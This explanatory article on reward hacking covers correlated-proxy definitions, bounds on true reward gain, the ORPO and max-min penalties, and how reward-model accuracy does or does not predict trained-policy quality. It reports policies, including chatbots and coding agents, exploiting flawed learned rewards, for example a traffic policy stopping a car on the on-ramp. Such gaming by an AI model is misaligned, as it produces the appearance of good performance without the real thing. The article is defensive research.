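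The oven example from earlier satisfies both premises. The learned reward is 10 too high for shutting a dish in the oven. If one transition in 10,000 involves the oven, the correlation with the true reward is 0.995. A robot that only uses the oven raises its average learned reward by about 10 standard deviations. Its average true reward stays the same, because oven transitions have the same average true reward as the others. If their average were lower, the robot would end up worse than before. The Mirage reward in PointMaze failed in a similar way, despite a correlation of 0.999 on random behaviour.

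### A definition of reward hacking

This kind of failure is usually called reward hacking, but researchers have found it hard to define. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it relative to a reference policy and uses "proxy" for any reward, learned or hand-written, that stands in for the true one.

Their definition relies on the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy π spends in each state-action pair:

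$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big]$$

A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of time, discounted by γ, that the policy spends in each state-action pair. The shares add up to 1, and the average reward weighted by them is (1 − γ) times the policy's expected return. A proxy is r-correlated if its Pearson correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over state-action pairs drawn from the reference policy's occupancy measure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

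The correlation requirement rules out proxies such as −R, which would train a bad policy but was never a reasonable stand-in for R. The reference policy also sets a threshold for bad performance, since a designer whose trained policy does worse could have kept the reference policy. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on the paper, Laidlaw (2025) describes the reference policy as the behaviour the designer had in mind or the behaviour that supplied the training data.

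Many learned rewards meet the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error is at most ε times the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. But the definition compares the rewards without removing potential shaping, which can give an otherwise perfect learned reward a low correlation, as in the three-place kitchen.

### Five cases of reward hacking

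Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. The table gives the median true return over five training runs.

| Environment | Proxy | True reward | Reference policy | Trained on proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed of all cars | Short commutes | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic | Leaves out political costs | Includes political costs | −12.3 | −29.6 |
| Glucose | Puts the cost of insulin first | Patient's health | −72,600 | −599,000 |
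| Chatbot | Small reward model | Much larger reward model | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Tomato garden | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler | Number of watered tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 |

In all five, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated under the reference policy. After training, this correlation broke down, and the policies mostly visited state-action pairs with high proxy reward and low true reward. The reference policies almost never reached these pairs.

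The traffic case shows how this happens. When people drive, a higher average speed usually goes with shorter commutes. The trained policy controls a few cars and learned to stop one of them on the motorway on-ramp. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely, which raises the average speed, but the cars behind the stopped one never arrive.

These results prove that a positive correlation under the reference policy is not enough to prevent reward hacking. They are weak evidence of how often hacking occurs despite such a correlation, because most of the environments were already known examples of reward hacking, and Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings so that it would occur. Only the chatbot environment uses a learned reward as its proxy, and its true reward is a gold reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on the gold model for comparison, because with enough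 optimization a policy could hack that model too.

### How much true reward a learned gain guarantees

If a new policy stays close enough to the reference policy, a gain in learned reward guarantees a gain in true reward. To find how close it must stay, let z be the true reward and ẑ the learned reward, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Their averages under the new policy, $\bar z$ and g, are the true gain and the learned gain in standard deviations.

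Now split the learned reward into a part aligned with the true reward and a remainder:

$$\hat z = r\,z+u$$

Under the reference policy, u is uncorrelated with z and has variance 1 − r². Averaging over the new policy gives the true gain, $g=r\bar z+\bar u$. This gain can therefore be small or negative only if the new policy has lowered the average of u.

How far it can raise u depends on how much its behaviour differs from the reference policy's. The chi-squared divergence measures this:

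$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

It is 0 if the two occupancy measures are the same. If the new policy spends all its time on something that the reference policy does a share p of the time, it is 1/p − 1, so 10 corresponds to a share of one in eleven. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\bar u$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, which gives the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues:

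$$\bar z\;\ge\;\frac{g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

If r = 0.9, the learned reward rises by 2 standard deviations and the divergence is 10, then the true reward must rise by at least (2 − √1.9)/0.9 = 0.69 standard deviations.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, have a tighter bound. One way to derive it is to split the true reward instead, as z = rẑ + w, where w is uncorrelated with ẑ and also has variance 1 − r². The true gain is then $rg+\bar w$. Raising the learned reward by g takes up g² of the divergence. Because w is uncorrelated with ẑ, that part of the change in behaviour has no effect on $\bar w$, and only the remaining χ² − g² can lower it:

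$$\bar z\;\ge\;r g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,(\chi^2-g^2)}$$

In the example, this is 1.8 − √(0.19 × 6) = 0.73. No better guarantee is possible from r, g and χ² alone, because for any policy some true reward with correlation r makes the gain exactly this small.

The table keeps r = 0.9 and g = 2 and changes only the divergence.

| Divergence | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.80 |
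| 10 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | −0.84 | −0.82 |
| 100 | −2.62 | −2.47 |

The first row has the smallest divergence at which a learned gain of 2 is possible, since χ² is never below g². Both guarantees disappear once the divergence passes

$$\frac{g^2}{1-r^2}$$

which is about 21 here. The tighter bound therefore gives a larger guarantee but doesn't certify any additional policies as improvements. The limit is 1.3 times g² for a correlation of 0.5, 5.3 times for 0.9 and 50 times for 0.99. At a correlation of 0.5, then, a policy has almost no room to change in any way that doesn't directly raise the learned reward.

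In the oven example, the robot that only uses the oven has a divergence of 9,999, which equals the limit. The guaranteed gain is therefore exactly 0, which matches the robot's actual true gain. The change in behaviour is just large enough to offset the correlation of 0.995 and the learned gain of 10 standard deviations.

If the new policy does anything the reference policy never does, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee. The bound can also be too pessimistic. For any r below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both returns, but the bound isn't positive for any policy.

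### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

The bounds allow for the worst possible errors. If the errors are well-behaved, the tempting argument is sound, at least for a policy that only chooses among things the reference policy already does.

If the true and learned rewards are jointly normal under the reference policy, then in standardized units a behaviour's expected true reward is r times its learned reward. Any selection based only on the learned reward therefore yields a true gain of exactly r times the learned gain. For example, choosing from the top 1% by learned reward gives a learned gain of 2.67 standard deviations and, with r = 0.9, a true gain of 2.40. This selection has a divergence of 99 from the reference policy, at which the tighter bound guarantees only that the true gain is at least −1.78.

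The result is very different if the correlation is the same but the learned reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. In the table, the learned reward equals the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. An error with a standard deviation of 0.48 then gives a correlation of 0.9. The table compares normal errors with errors that follow Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, for which the chance of an error larger than x falls roughly as 1/x³.

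| Behaviour selected by learned reward | True gain, normal errors | True gain, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Top 1 in a million | 4.5 | 0.1 |

The shape of the errors hardly matters under mild selection, but under strong selection heavy-tailed errors largely determine which behaviour is selected, because a very high learned reward is far more likely to come from a very large error than from a very high true reward. In the last row, the selected behaviour has an average learned reward about 39 standard deviations above the mean, but it is hardly better than ordinary behaviour. A correlation computed on a few thousand transitions gives almost no information about which column applies, since the errors that matter under strong selection are too rare to appear in the sample.

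The shape of the errors also affects which safeguards work. Chatbot developers usually subtract from the learned reward a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy. To calculate this divergence, they divide the new policy's probability of each response by the reference policy's, take the logarithm, and average over the new policy's responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high learned reward at a tiny KL divergence while its true reward is no better than the reference policy's. With light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward, relaxing the penalty raises the true reward. Their measurements of existing reward models were consistent with light-tailed errors, but future models may differ.

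An extreme example shows the weakness of the KL penalty. Suppose the reference policy takes an action once in a trillion times. The action's true reward is average, but its learned reward is 436,000 standard deviations too high. This error alone lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. A new policy that takes the action once in a thousand times gains 436 standard deviations of learned reward and no true reward. Its KL divergence is only 0.02, so the penalty hardly affects it. Its chi-squared divergence is a million, because chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to how many times more likely the action has become, while KL divergence grows with the logarithm of that ratio.

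### Penalizing changes in behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues turn their bound into a training objective. They maximize the learned return, scaled by 1 − γ, minus a penalty:

$$J(\pi,\hat R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}\qquad\text{with}\quad\lambda=\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the learned reward under the reference policy. A higher correlation permits a weaker penalty.

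This penalty differs from the usual one for chatbots in using chi-squared instead of KL divergence and in comparing occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. The second change matters when small differences accumulate. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure includes the glucose level, so it reflects the drift. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement. For a chatbot that answers one prompt with one reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

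Occupancy measures can't be computed exactly in a large environment, so Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures, which is enough to estimate the penalty.

The table gives true returns with chi-squared penalties and the best λ for each. For occupancy, it shows the better of two versions, one of which compares only states.

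| Environment | Reference policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −12.3 | −10.7 | −2.7 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −74,800 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomato garden | 5.9 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

The occupancy penalty prevented reward hacking in all four environments and improved on the reference policy. In the glucose simulator, it achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, it achieved only 16%, perhaps because much better policies behave too differently from the reference policy. The tomato result is higher than the result of training on the true reward, so the last column isn't an upper limit.

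For the chatbot, the chi-squared penalty raised the median score from 16.4 to 16.9, and the KL penalty raised it to 16.8. The KL penalty was less reliable. Another language model compared the trained chatbots' replies with the reference model's. The five chatbots trained with a chi-squared penalty won 52% to 54% of these comparisons, while those trained with a KL penalty won 12% to 54%, because one training run ended in reward hacking.

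These figures depend on choosing λ by the true return, which is unknown in practice. In each of the four environments in the table, the best result for occupancy came from λ = 0.2$\hat\sigma$, the value the formula gives for a correlation of 0.98. In the traffic simulator, halving λ (equivalent to a correlation of 0.995) made some runs much worse, and halving it again (0.999) gave a median return of −54,350, almost as bad as with no penalty. A designer who overestimates the correlation by 0.02 can therefore lose nearly all the protection.

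### Training against the worst true reward

Liu and colleagues use their tighter bound for training. They imagine an adversary who looks at the policy and picks the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the learned one. The policy then maximizes its return under that reward, which is why they call the method max-min. The adversary's best choice has an exact formula, so there is no need to train a second agent, and the policy simply maximizes

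$$r g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,(\chi^2-g^2)}$$

This puts much more weight on the penalty than ORPO does when r is small. At r = 0.1, the penalty's weight relative to the learned gain is 9.9, compared with 1.0 in ORPO. At r = 0.9 the two weights are close, at 0.48 and 0.44.

Liu and colleagues also have a linear version, in which the adversary can only change the weights of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This rules out implausible true rewards. A designer can also see from the adversary's weights which features the policy neglects. The linear version lost some of its advantage when they tested it on features left out of training.

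The reference policies here have somewhat different returns from those of Laidlaw and colleagues, so the figures aren't comparable between the two papers.

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | – |
| Tomato garden | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | – |
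| Chatbot | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | – |

On the actual true reward, max-min does better than ORPO in two environments and worse in three. Its advantage is in the worst case. Under the worst possible true reward in the traffic simulator, with both methods set to r = 0.3, max-min averaged 268 standard deviations below the reference policy and ORPO averaged 51,300 below. In the glucose simulator, at r = 0.9, max-min averaged 1.7 standard deviations below and ORPO 255.

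Even the better figures are negative, so none of these policies is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy. A policy that copied the reference policy would have a worst case of 0, so the trained max-min policies are well short of the best solution to their own objective. Most of them did improve the true return, however.

One likely cause is the network that estimates the occupancy ratios. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO updated it too few times, so it underestimated how unusual the new behaviour was. Policies therefore still visited state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited. Training the network for longer reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the network flagged no such pairs for any policy, but it may simply have failed to detect them.

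### Guessing the correlation

Both methods need a value for r, and the designer usually doesn't know it. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies with different assumed values. The true returns vary a great deal:

| Assumed r | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1,428 | −18.5 | −169,300 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | −750 | −19.3 | −118,300 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | −1,034 | −13.8 | −125,100 | 7.4 |
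| 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.0 | −51,700 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.1 | −48,200 | 0.4 |
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79,700 | 6.0 |

No row beats the reference policy in all four environments. An assumed correlation of 0.3 works for traffic and tomatoes but leads to reward hacking in the other two environments, and 0.7 does the reverse.

The policy fails at high values of r because it relies too much on the learned reward. The failures at low values are more surprising. If the learned gain is positive, underestimating r only makes the guarantee more cautious, so a policy that actually maximized the objective should do at least as well as the reference policy. Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to excessive caution, but caution alone would keep the policy close to the reference policy, and the trained policy does far worse. Errors in training or in the estimated divergence seem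 a more likely explanation.

For their main results, they chose the r with the best worst-case return, which doesn't require the true reward. This gave 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for glucose. They also suggest measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and using the lower end of a confidence interval for r. They propose, but haven't tested, looking for a policy that does nearly as well under every r as the best policy for that r.

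### Repairing the reward

A penalty keeps the policy where the correlation holds. The alternative is to let the policy leave that region, observe its behavior and correct the learned reward there. The repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues does this by adding a correction to a flawed hand-written reward, learned from people's comparisons of the trained policy's trajectories with a reference policy's.

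Such comparisons reveal errors that ordinary sampling can miss. In the oven example, a robot trained on the flawed reward uses the oven constantly, so the first comparison shows the problem.

One comparison can't determine how to correct the reward, however. Suppose a person prefers a trajectory that leaves the dish on the counter to one that shuts it in the oven, but the reward ranks them the other way round. The method could lower the reward for the oven or raise the reward for the counter. Raising the reward for the counter might rank it above the shelf, which would be a new error.

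Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect most harmful errors to be rewards that are too high, so their loss function favours lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory. Write c(τ) for the total correction along a trajectory. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\underset{\text{ranked correctly}}{\operatorname{mean}}\big[c(\tau_1)^2+c(\tau_2)^2\big]+\lambda_2\underset{\text{ranked wrongly}}{\operatorname{mean}}\big[c(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

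The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss for the corrected reward. The second penalizes any correction to pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. The third penalizes corrections to the preferred trajectory in a wrongly ranked pair, which favors lowering the other trajectory's reward instead. The weights on the second and third terms shrink over successive rounds, so the method can still raise rewards that were too low.

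In benchmarks for reward hacking, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. This makes sense if the original reward is wrong on only a few kinds of transition. A poor reference policy also matters less with this method than with a strong penalty that keeps the new policy close to the reference.

The repair may barely change the correlation on the reference policy's behaviour. Removing the oven bonus raises the correlation only from 0.995 to 1, but it completely changes what a trained robot does. Training the next policy may also expose a different error, so the repair takes several rounds.

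## How well the correlation predicts the policy that results

People measure how well a learned reward agrees with the true one because they hope the reward with the higher score will train the better policy. Testing this requires a second correlation, computed across reward functions instead of trajectories, between each reward's score and the true return of the policy trained on it. Suppose three learned rewards have a Kendall's τ of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with the true reward, and policies trained on them earn true returns of 5, 7 and 6. All three rewards track the true one well, but the Spearman correlation between score and return is −0.5.

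Skalse and colleagues found a correlation of up to 0.88 between distance and regret in random environments. They used the best policy for each reward, so their result leaves out everything that can go wrong in training. Much of the evidence that includes training comes from language models, where developers have hundreds of reward models to choose from and can't afford a training run for each.

### Pairwise accuracy

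Language-model researchers usually report pairwise accuracy instead of τ. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of replies to the same prompt that the reward model ranks correctly. Without ties, it equals (1 + τ)/2. Because the replies in a pair share a prompt, differences between prompts don't inflate it.

Developers use reward models in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest learned reward. The language model doesn't change, and with N = 16 no reply can become more than 16 times as likely as before. The other method, reinforcement learning, changes the language model over many steps and has no such limit. Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the learned rewards, while best-of-N uses only their order.

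### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same language model and flipped a different share of the preference labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as learned rewards, which made 90 pairings. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of prompts with a better and a worse reply to each. They then improved a language model with each learned reward and computed

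$$\frac{J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here J is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\hat\pi$ is the policy optimized for the learned reward, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimized for the gold reward with the same settings. The measure is the share of the possible gain that optimizing the learned reward achieves, so higher is better, although Wen and colleagues call it a measure of regret.

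| Correlation of accuracy with share of gain | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was run without a KL penalty. Reward model accuracy was clearly informative about the resulting gains, but reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different gains. The 90 pairings reuse the same ten models, so they provide much less information than 90 independent tests would.

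To see how much accuracy ought to reveal, Wen and colleagues assumed that the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. With such normal errors, the true gain is again a fixed share of the learned gain. They computed the share numerically, but there is a simple formula for it. If a is the accuracy, the share is

$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

which gives 0.21 for an accuracy of 65%, 0.5 for 75% and 0.90 for 90%. Such noise never turns a gain into a loss, but in the experiments the gold score sometimes did fall. With the model trained on unflipped labels as gold, it hardly dropped as best-of-N selection became stronger. With the model trained on 15% flipped labels as gold, it dropped for nearly all the learned rewards, including some whose accuracy was similar to that of rewards in the first group. The errors must therefore have had some other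 shape, and accuracy doesn't show which.

### Why the spread of the rewards matters

A reward model that orders every pair correctly can still be a poor one to train on. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, the variance of the learned reward across the current policy's replies to a prompt.

The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each reply y, where a higher number makes the reply more likely. Training moves each number in proportion to

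$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_y}\,\mathbb E_\pi[\hat R]=\pi(y)\,\big(\hat R(y)-\mathbb E_\pi[\hat R]\big)$$

If all the likely replies have nearly the same learned reward, the bracket is close to zero for them. The bracket may be large for unlikely replies, but their π(y) is tiny. The policy therefore changes little, however the learned reward ranks the replies.

Consider two learned rewards for a kitchen robot that puts half the dishes on their own shelf and half on the counter, and almost never breaks one.

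| Outcome | Starting probability | True reward | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own shelf | 50% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Counter | 50% | 1 | 0.98 | −1 |
| Broken dish | almost 0 | −10 | −1 | 0 |

Reward A ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward B wrongly ranks a broken dish above one on the counter, so its accuracy is 67%. But the gap between shelf and counter is 0.02 under A and 2 under B, and the robot learns to use the shelf 100 times faster with B. Nearly all of A's range separates a broken dish from the other two outcomes, and this robot already avoids breaking dishes.

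The ranking of the two rewards reverses for a clumsier robot that leaves about half the dishes on the counter, breaks about half and almost never puts one on the shelf. Training on reward A quickly stops this robot from breaking dishes, while training on B at first makes it break more. Neither reward is better for every starting policy, so a benchmark that ignores the policy can't rank them correctly for both robots.

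Razin and colleagues prove general versions of both points. For language models, the time needed to raise the expected reward, true or learned, by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The second proof covers only the simple kind of policy above, and all the proofs assume exact gradients.

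Multiplying reward A by 100 would fix the problem for the first robot, but if a learned reward contains noise, multiplying it magnifies the noise too. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. They report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO, a training algorithm that uses rewards measured relative to a group of replies to the same prompt.

The main experiment used a small language model, a gold reward model and six other reward models. Five were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own replies and replies from an existing dataset. The sixth compressed the gold rewards without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained models, along with the compressed model and the gold model.

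| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's replies | Accuracy, dataset's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's replies only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half and half | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Dataset's replies only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed gold | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. For the first couple of passes, a learned reward trained the policy faster than the gold reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the gold reward, and some reversed.

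These correlations cover only six reward models. Among the five ordinary ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's replies rise together, so only the artificial sixth model separates their effects. The experiment confirms that an accurate reward can vary too little for the policy to learn quickly, but gives little evidence of how often this happens with reward models trained in practice. A second experiment used four public reward models. The one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own reward, but not in the gold reward, because that model was inaccurate. The best of the four reward models differed between language models.

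For best-of-N, Razin and colleagues prove that perfect accuracy is enough. Compressing the rewards doesn't change which reply comes first.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses on a much larger scale. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most areas the reward model has to score one correct reply above three wrong ones, so guessing would pass 25% of prompts. A model that orders 80% of pairs correctly would pass only 51% of such prompts if its three comparisons were independent.

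One study used 113 reward models to choose among 16 replies from one language model, on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its choices was 0.87. The models' benchmark scores varied widely, which tends to raise a correlation.

Limited resources restricted the reinforcement learning experiments to 17 reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 over nine tests before this training. Reward models with low benchmark scores trained worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all trained policies with about the same test average. That average was close to the 60.3 of an existing model trained directly on the same preference data, without a reward model.

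Some reward models were exceptions to this pattern, including several with top benchmark scores. Policies trained with them improved little or not at all. These reward models either came from a different parent model than the policy or had learned from different prompts than those used in reinforcement learning. A different parent hurt performance most, and weakening the KL penalty didn't fix this. Malik and colleagues describe this as a difference between on-policy and off-policy reward models, but they don't establish the mechanism. Other benchmarks they checked also predicted results well for best-of-N but poorly for reinforcement learning.

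### Personal preferences

A benchmark can predict how well the resulting policy performs better than other benchmarks do, and still predict it poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models pick the reply that suits a particular user. Each test pairs two replies of good general quality, only one of which meets the user's own criteria. The best model reached 75.9% accuracy in its best subject area.

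The benchmark's validation used six reward models to improve a small language model, and a larger language model judged the results against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and outcome was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. For two older personalized benchmarks, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.14.

Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor, which seems too strong. If six models were in random order, the rank correlation would be at least 0.26 about one time in three and at least 0.37 about one time in four. They point out that each accuracy rests on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area, so the ranking by accuracy is fairly precise, but that doesn't make up for having so few reward models. Their benchmark does better on measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking, but those results come from the same six models.

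### Reasoning and coding agents

The link between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy also remains poorly understood for longer tasks, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing a reply. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlation between such models' accuracy and the performance of the policies they trained was only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. It was 0.37 on HelpSteer3, but the models' accuracies there were all between 73% and 76%, and such small differences make a correlation hard to detect. On the same benchmark, a score based on both accuracy and a check of the written reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with policy performance. The comparison includes the paper's own models, which are meant to give better reasons, so a gap between them and the other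 models could account for much of that correlation.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models that read a coding agent's attempt to fix a software problem and estimate whether it worked. When used to pick the best of several attempts, the models raised the success rate by nearly the same amount, 4.7 percentage points for the first and 4.5 for the second. In reinforcement learning, however, the first model supported steady improvement, while training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

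Shum and colleagues found two differences that best-of-N had hidden. The first model was better at separating successful attempts from failed ones. Its AUC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, was 0.095 higher. It was also three times better calibrated, meaning its estimated probabilities were closer to the actual success rates. Best-of-N requires only that a good attempt scores highest, but in reinforcement learning the agent learns from the scores of all its attempts.

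With only two reward models, we can't tell which difference between them mattered. Wen and colleagues found almost no relation between a reward model's calibration and the resulting policy's performance, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. But their reward models learned only from comparisons, so calibration may be a less natural test for them.

A policy's training reward cannot replace these scores. *CircuitLens* (2026) trained language models on different selections of problems with automatically checked answers. Training reward correlated at −0.18 with later accuracy, and the selection with the lowest reward gave the best results on two mathematics tests. A low training reward may mean only that the training problems were hard.

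### Robots that push blocks

In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) tested six learned rewards on a simulated robot with a medium-length stick, which pushes three blocks into a goal zone. The rewards were learned from videos of robots with other shapes. They compared true and learned returns on 400 held-out demonstrations by the medium-stick robot, then trained it on each reward.

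| Method | Kendall's τ | Pairwise accuracy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-RLHF: preferences between demonstrations | 0.80 | 85% | Good |
| XIRL: successful demonstrations only | 0.78 | 84% | Best, all three blocks |
| XIRL: demonstrations of mixed quality | 0.61 | 75% | No block near the goal |
| Goal classifier | 0.61 | 76% | Poor |
| XIRL-Buckets: mixed quality, sorted into groups | 0.52 | 71% | Nearly as good as X-RLHF |
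| XTriplets: comparisons of three demonstrations | 0.44 | 67% | Poor |

XIRL-Buckets trained a far better policy than two methods with higher agreement with the true reward. The paper makes the same claim about XTriplets in one passage, but its results section describes the XTriplets policy as similar to the goal classifier's. The accuracies are about five points lower than τ implies, probably because demonstrations in which no block moved tie at zero and count as errors.

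How the rewards change over time explains some of these results. XIRL matches similar moments in different videos and rewards the robot for getting closer to the final state. When trained on mixed demonstrations, it treats the end of every video as a success, so its reward jumps at the end of failed attempts too. When trained on successful demonstrations, it rewards steady progress, even while the robot moves away from the goal to fetch another block. This reward produced a better policy than the true reward, which changes only when a block enters or leaves the zone. X-RLHF had the highest agreement with the true reward, but its reward hardly rose after the second block, and the robot learned to push as many blocks as it could in one go.

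Lee and colleagues found a much closer relation, with a correlation of 0.83 between reward accuracy and policy performance. They took one model before reward training and at several stages during it, measured each version's average error on held-out robot episodes, and used each version to train policies on three simulated tasks. These versions varied widely in quality but had the same design, whereas Mattson and colleagues compared methods that produce rewards of quite different shapes.

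The format of the reward also mattered. When Lee and colleagues trained a model to predict only success or failure, policies learned much more slowly than with progress scores from 1 to 5, although the true success signal worked well as a reward.

### Correlations that include easy comparisons

Choosing what to include in the second correlation can inflate it, much as choosing the trajectories inflates the first. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *WorldArena 2.0*. They trained robot policies inside seven world models, learned simulators that predict what the robot will see next. They paired each world model with three kinds of learned reward on two tasks, and measured each policy's success in a standard simulator.

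They then tested whether the world models that do well with one kind of reward also do well with another. This correlation is between two sets of success rates, so it doesn't measure how well any of the rewards tracks the true one. For a reward from a small trained network and one from a general vision-language model, the correlation was 0.92 over both tasks. That figure includes two baselines, a policy with no reinforcement learning and one trained in the real simulator, whose results don't depend on the learned reward. Without the baselines, the correlation drops to 0.77.

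Pooling the two tasks did not strengthen the correlation, although Jin and colleagues warn that it can. Across the seven world models alone, the correlation calculated from the paper's success rates is 0.79 on one task and 0.86 on the other, both slightly higher than the pooled 0.77. Only the baselines inflated the correlation, because one is near the bottom and the other at the top on both tasks. A study of reward models that includes an untrained policy and a policy trained on the true reward would inflate its correlation in the same way. Each success rate also comes from a single training run and its best checkpoint, so small differences between world models mean little.

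### When a higher score helps

Scores work well for choosing a reward model for best-of-N and for telling bad reward models from decent ones, but they are a weak basis for choosing among decent ones for reinforcement learning, especially when those differ in parent model or in the shape of their rewards.

How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the resulting policy depends somewhat on the choice of test pairs. For PPO, Wen and colleagues got the best predictions from pairs of an excellent and a middling reply, since training moves the policy towards excellent replies. For best-of-N, pairs of a middling and a poor reply worked better. Scoring five replies per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from about 0.64 to at most 0.69 for PPO. Changing the test prompts lowered it. Matching the subject did not ensure a high correlation either. Accuracy on mathematics prompts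 had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the gain in mathematics after PPO.

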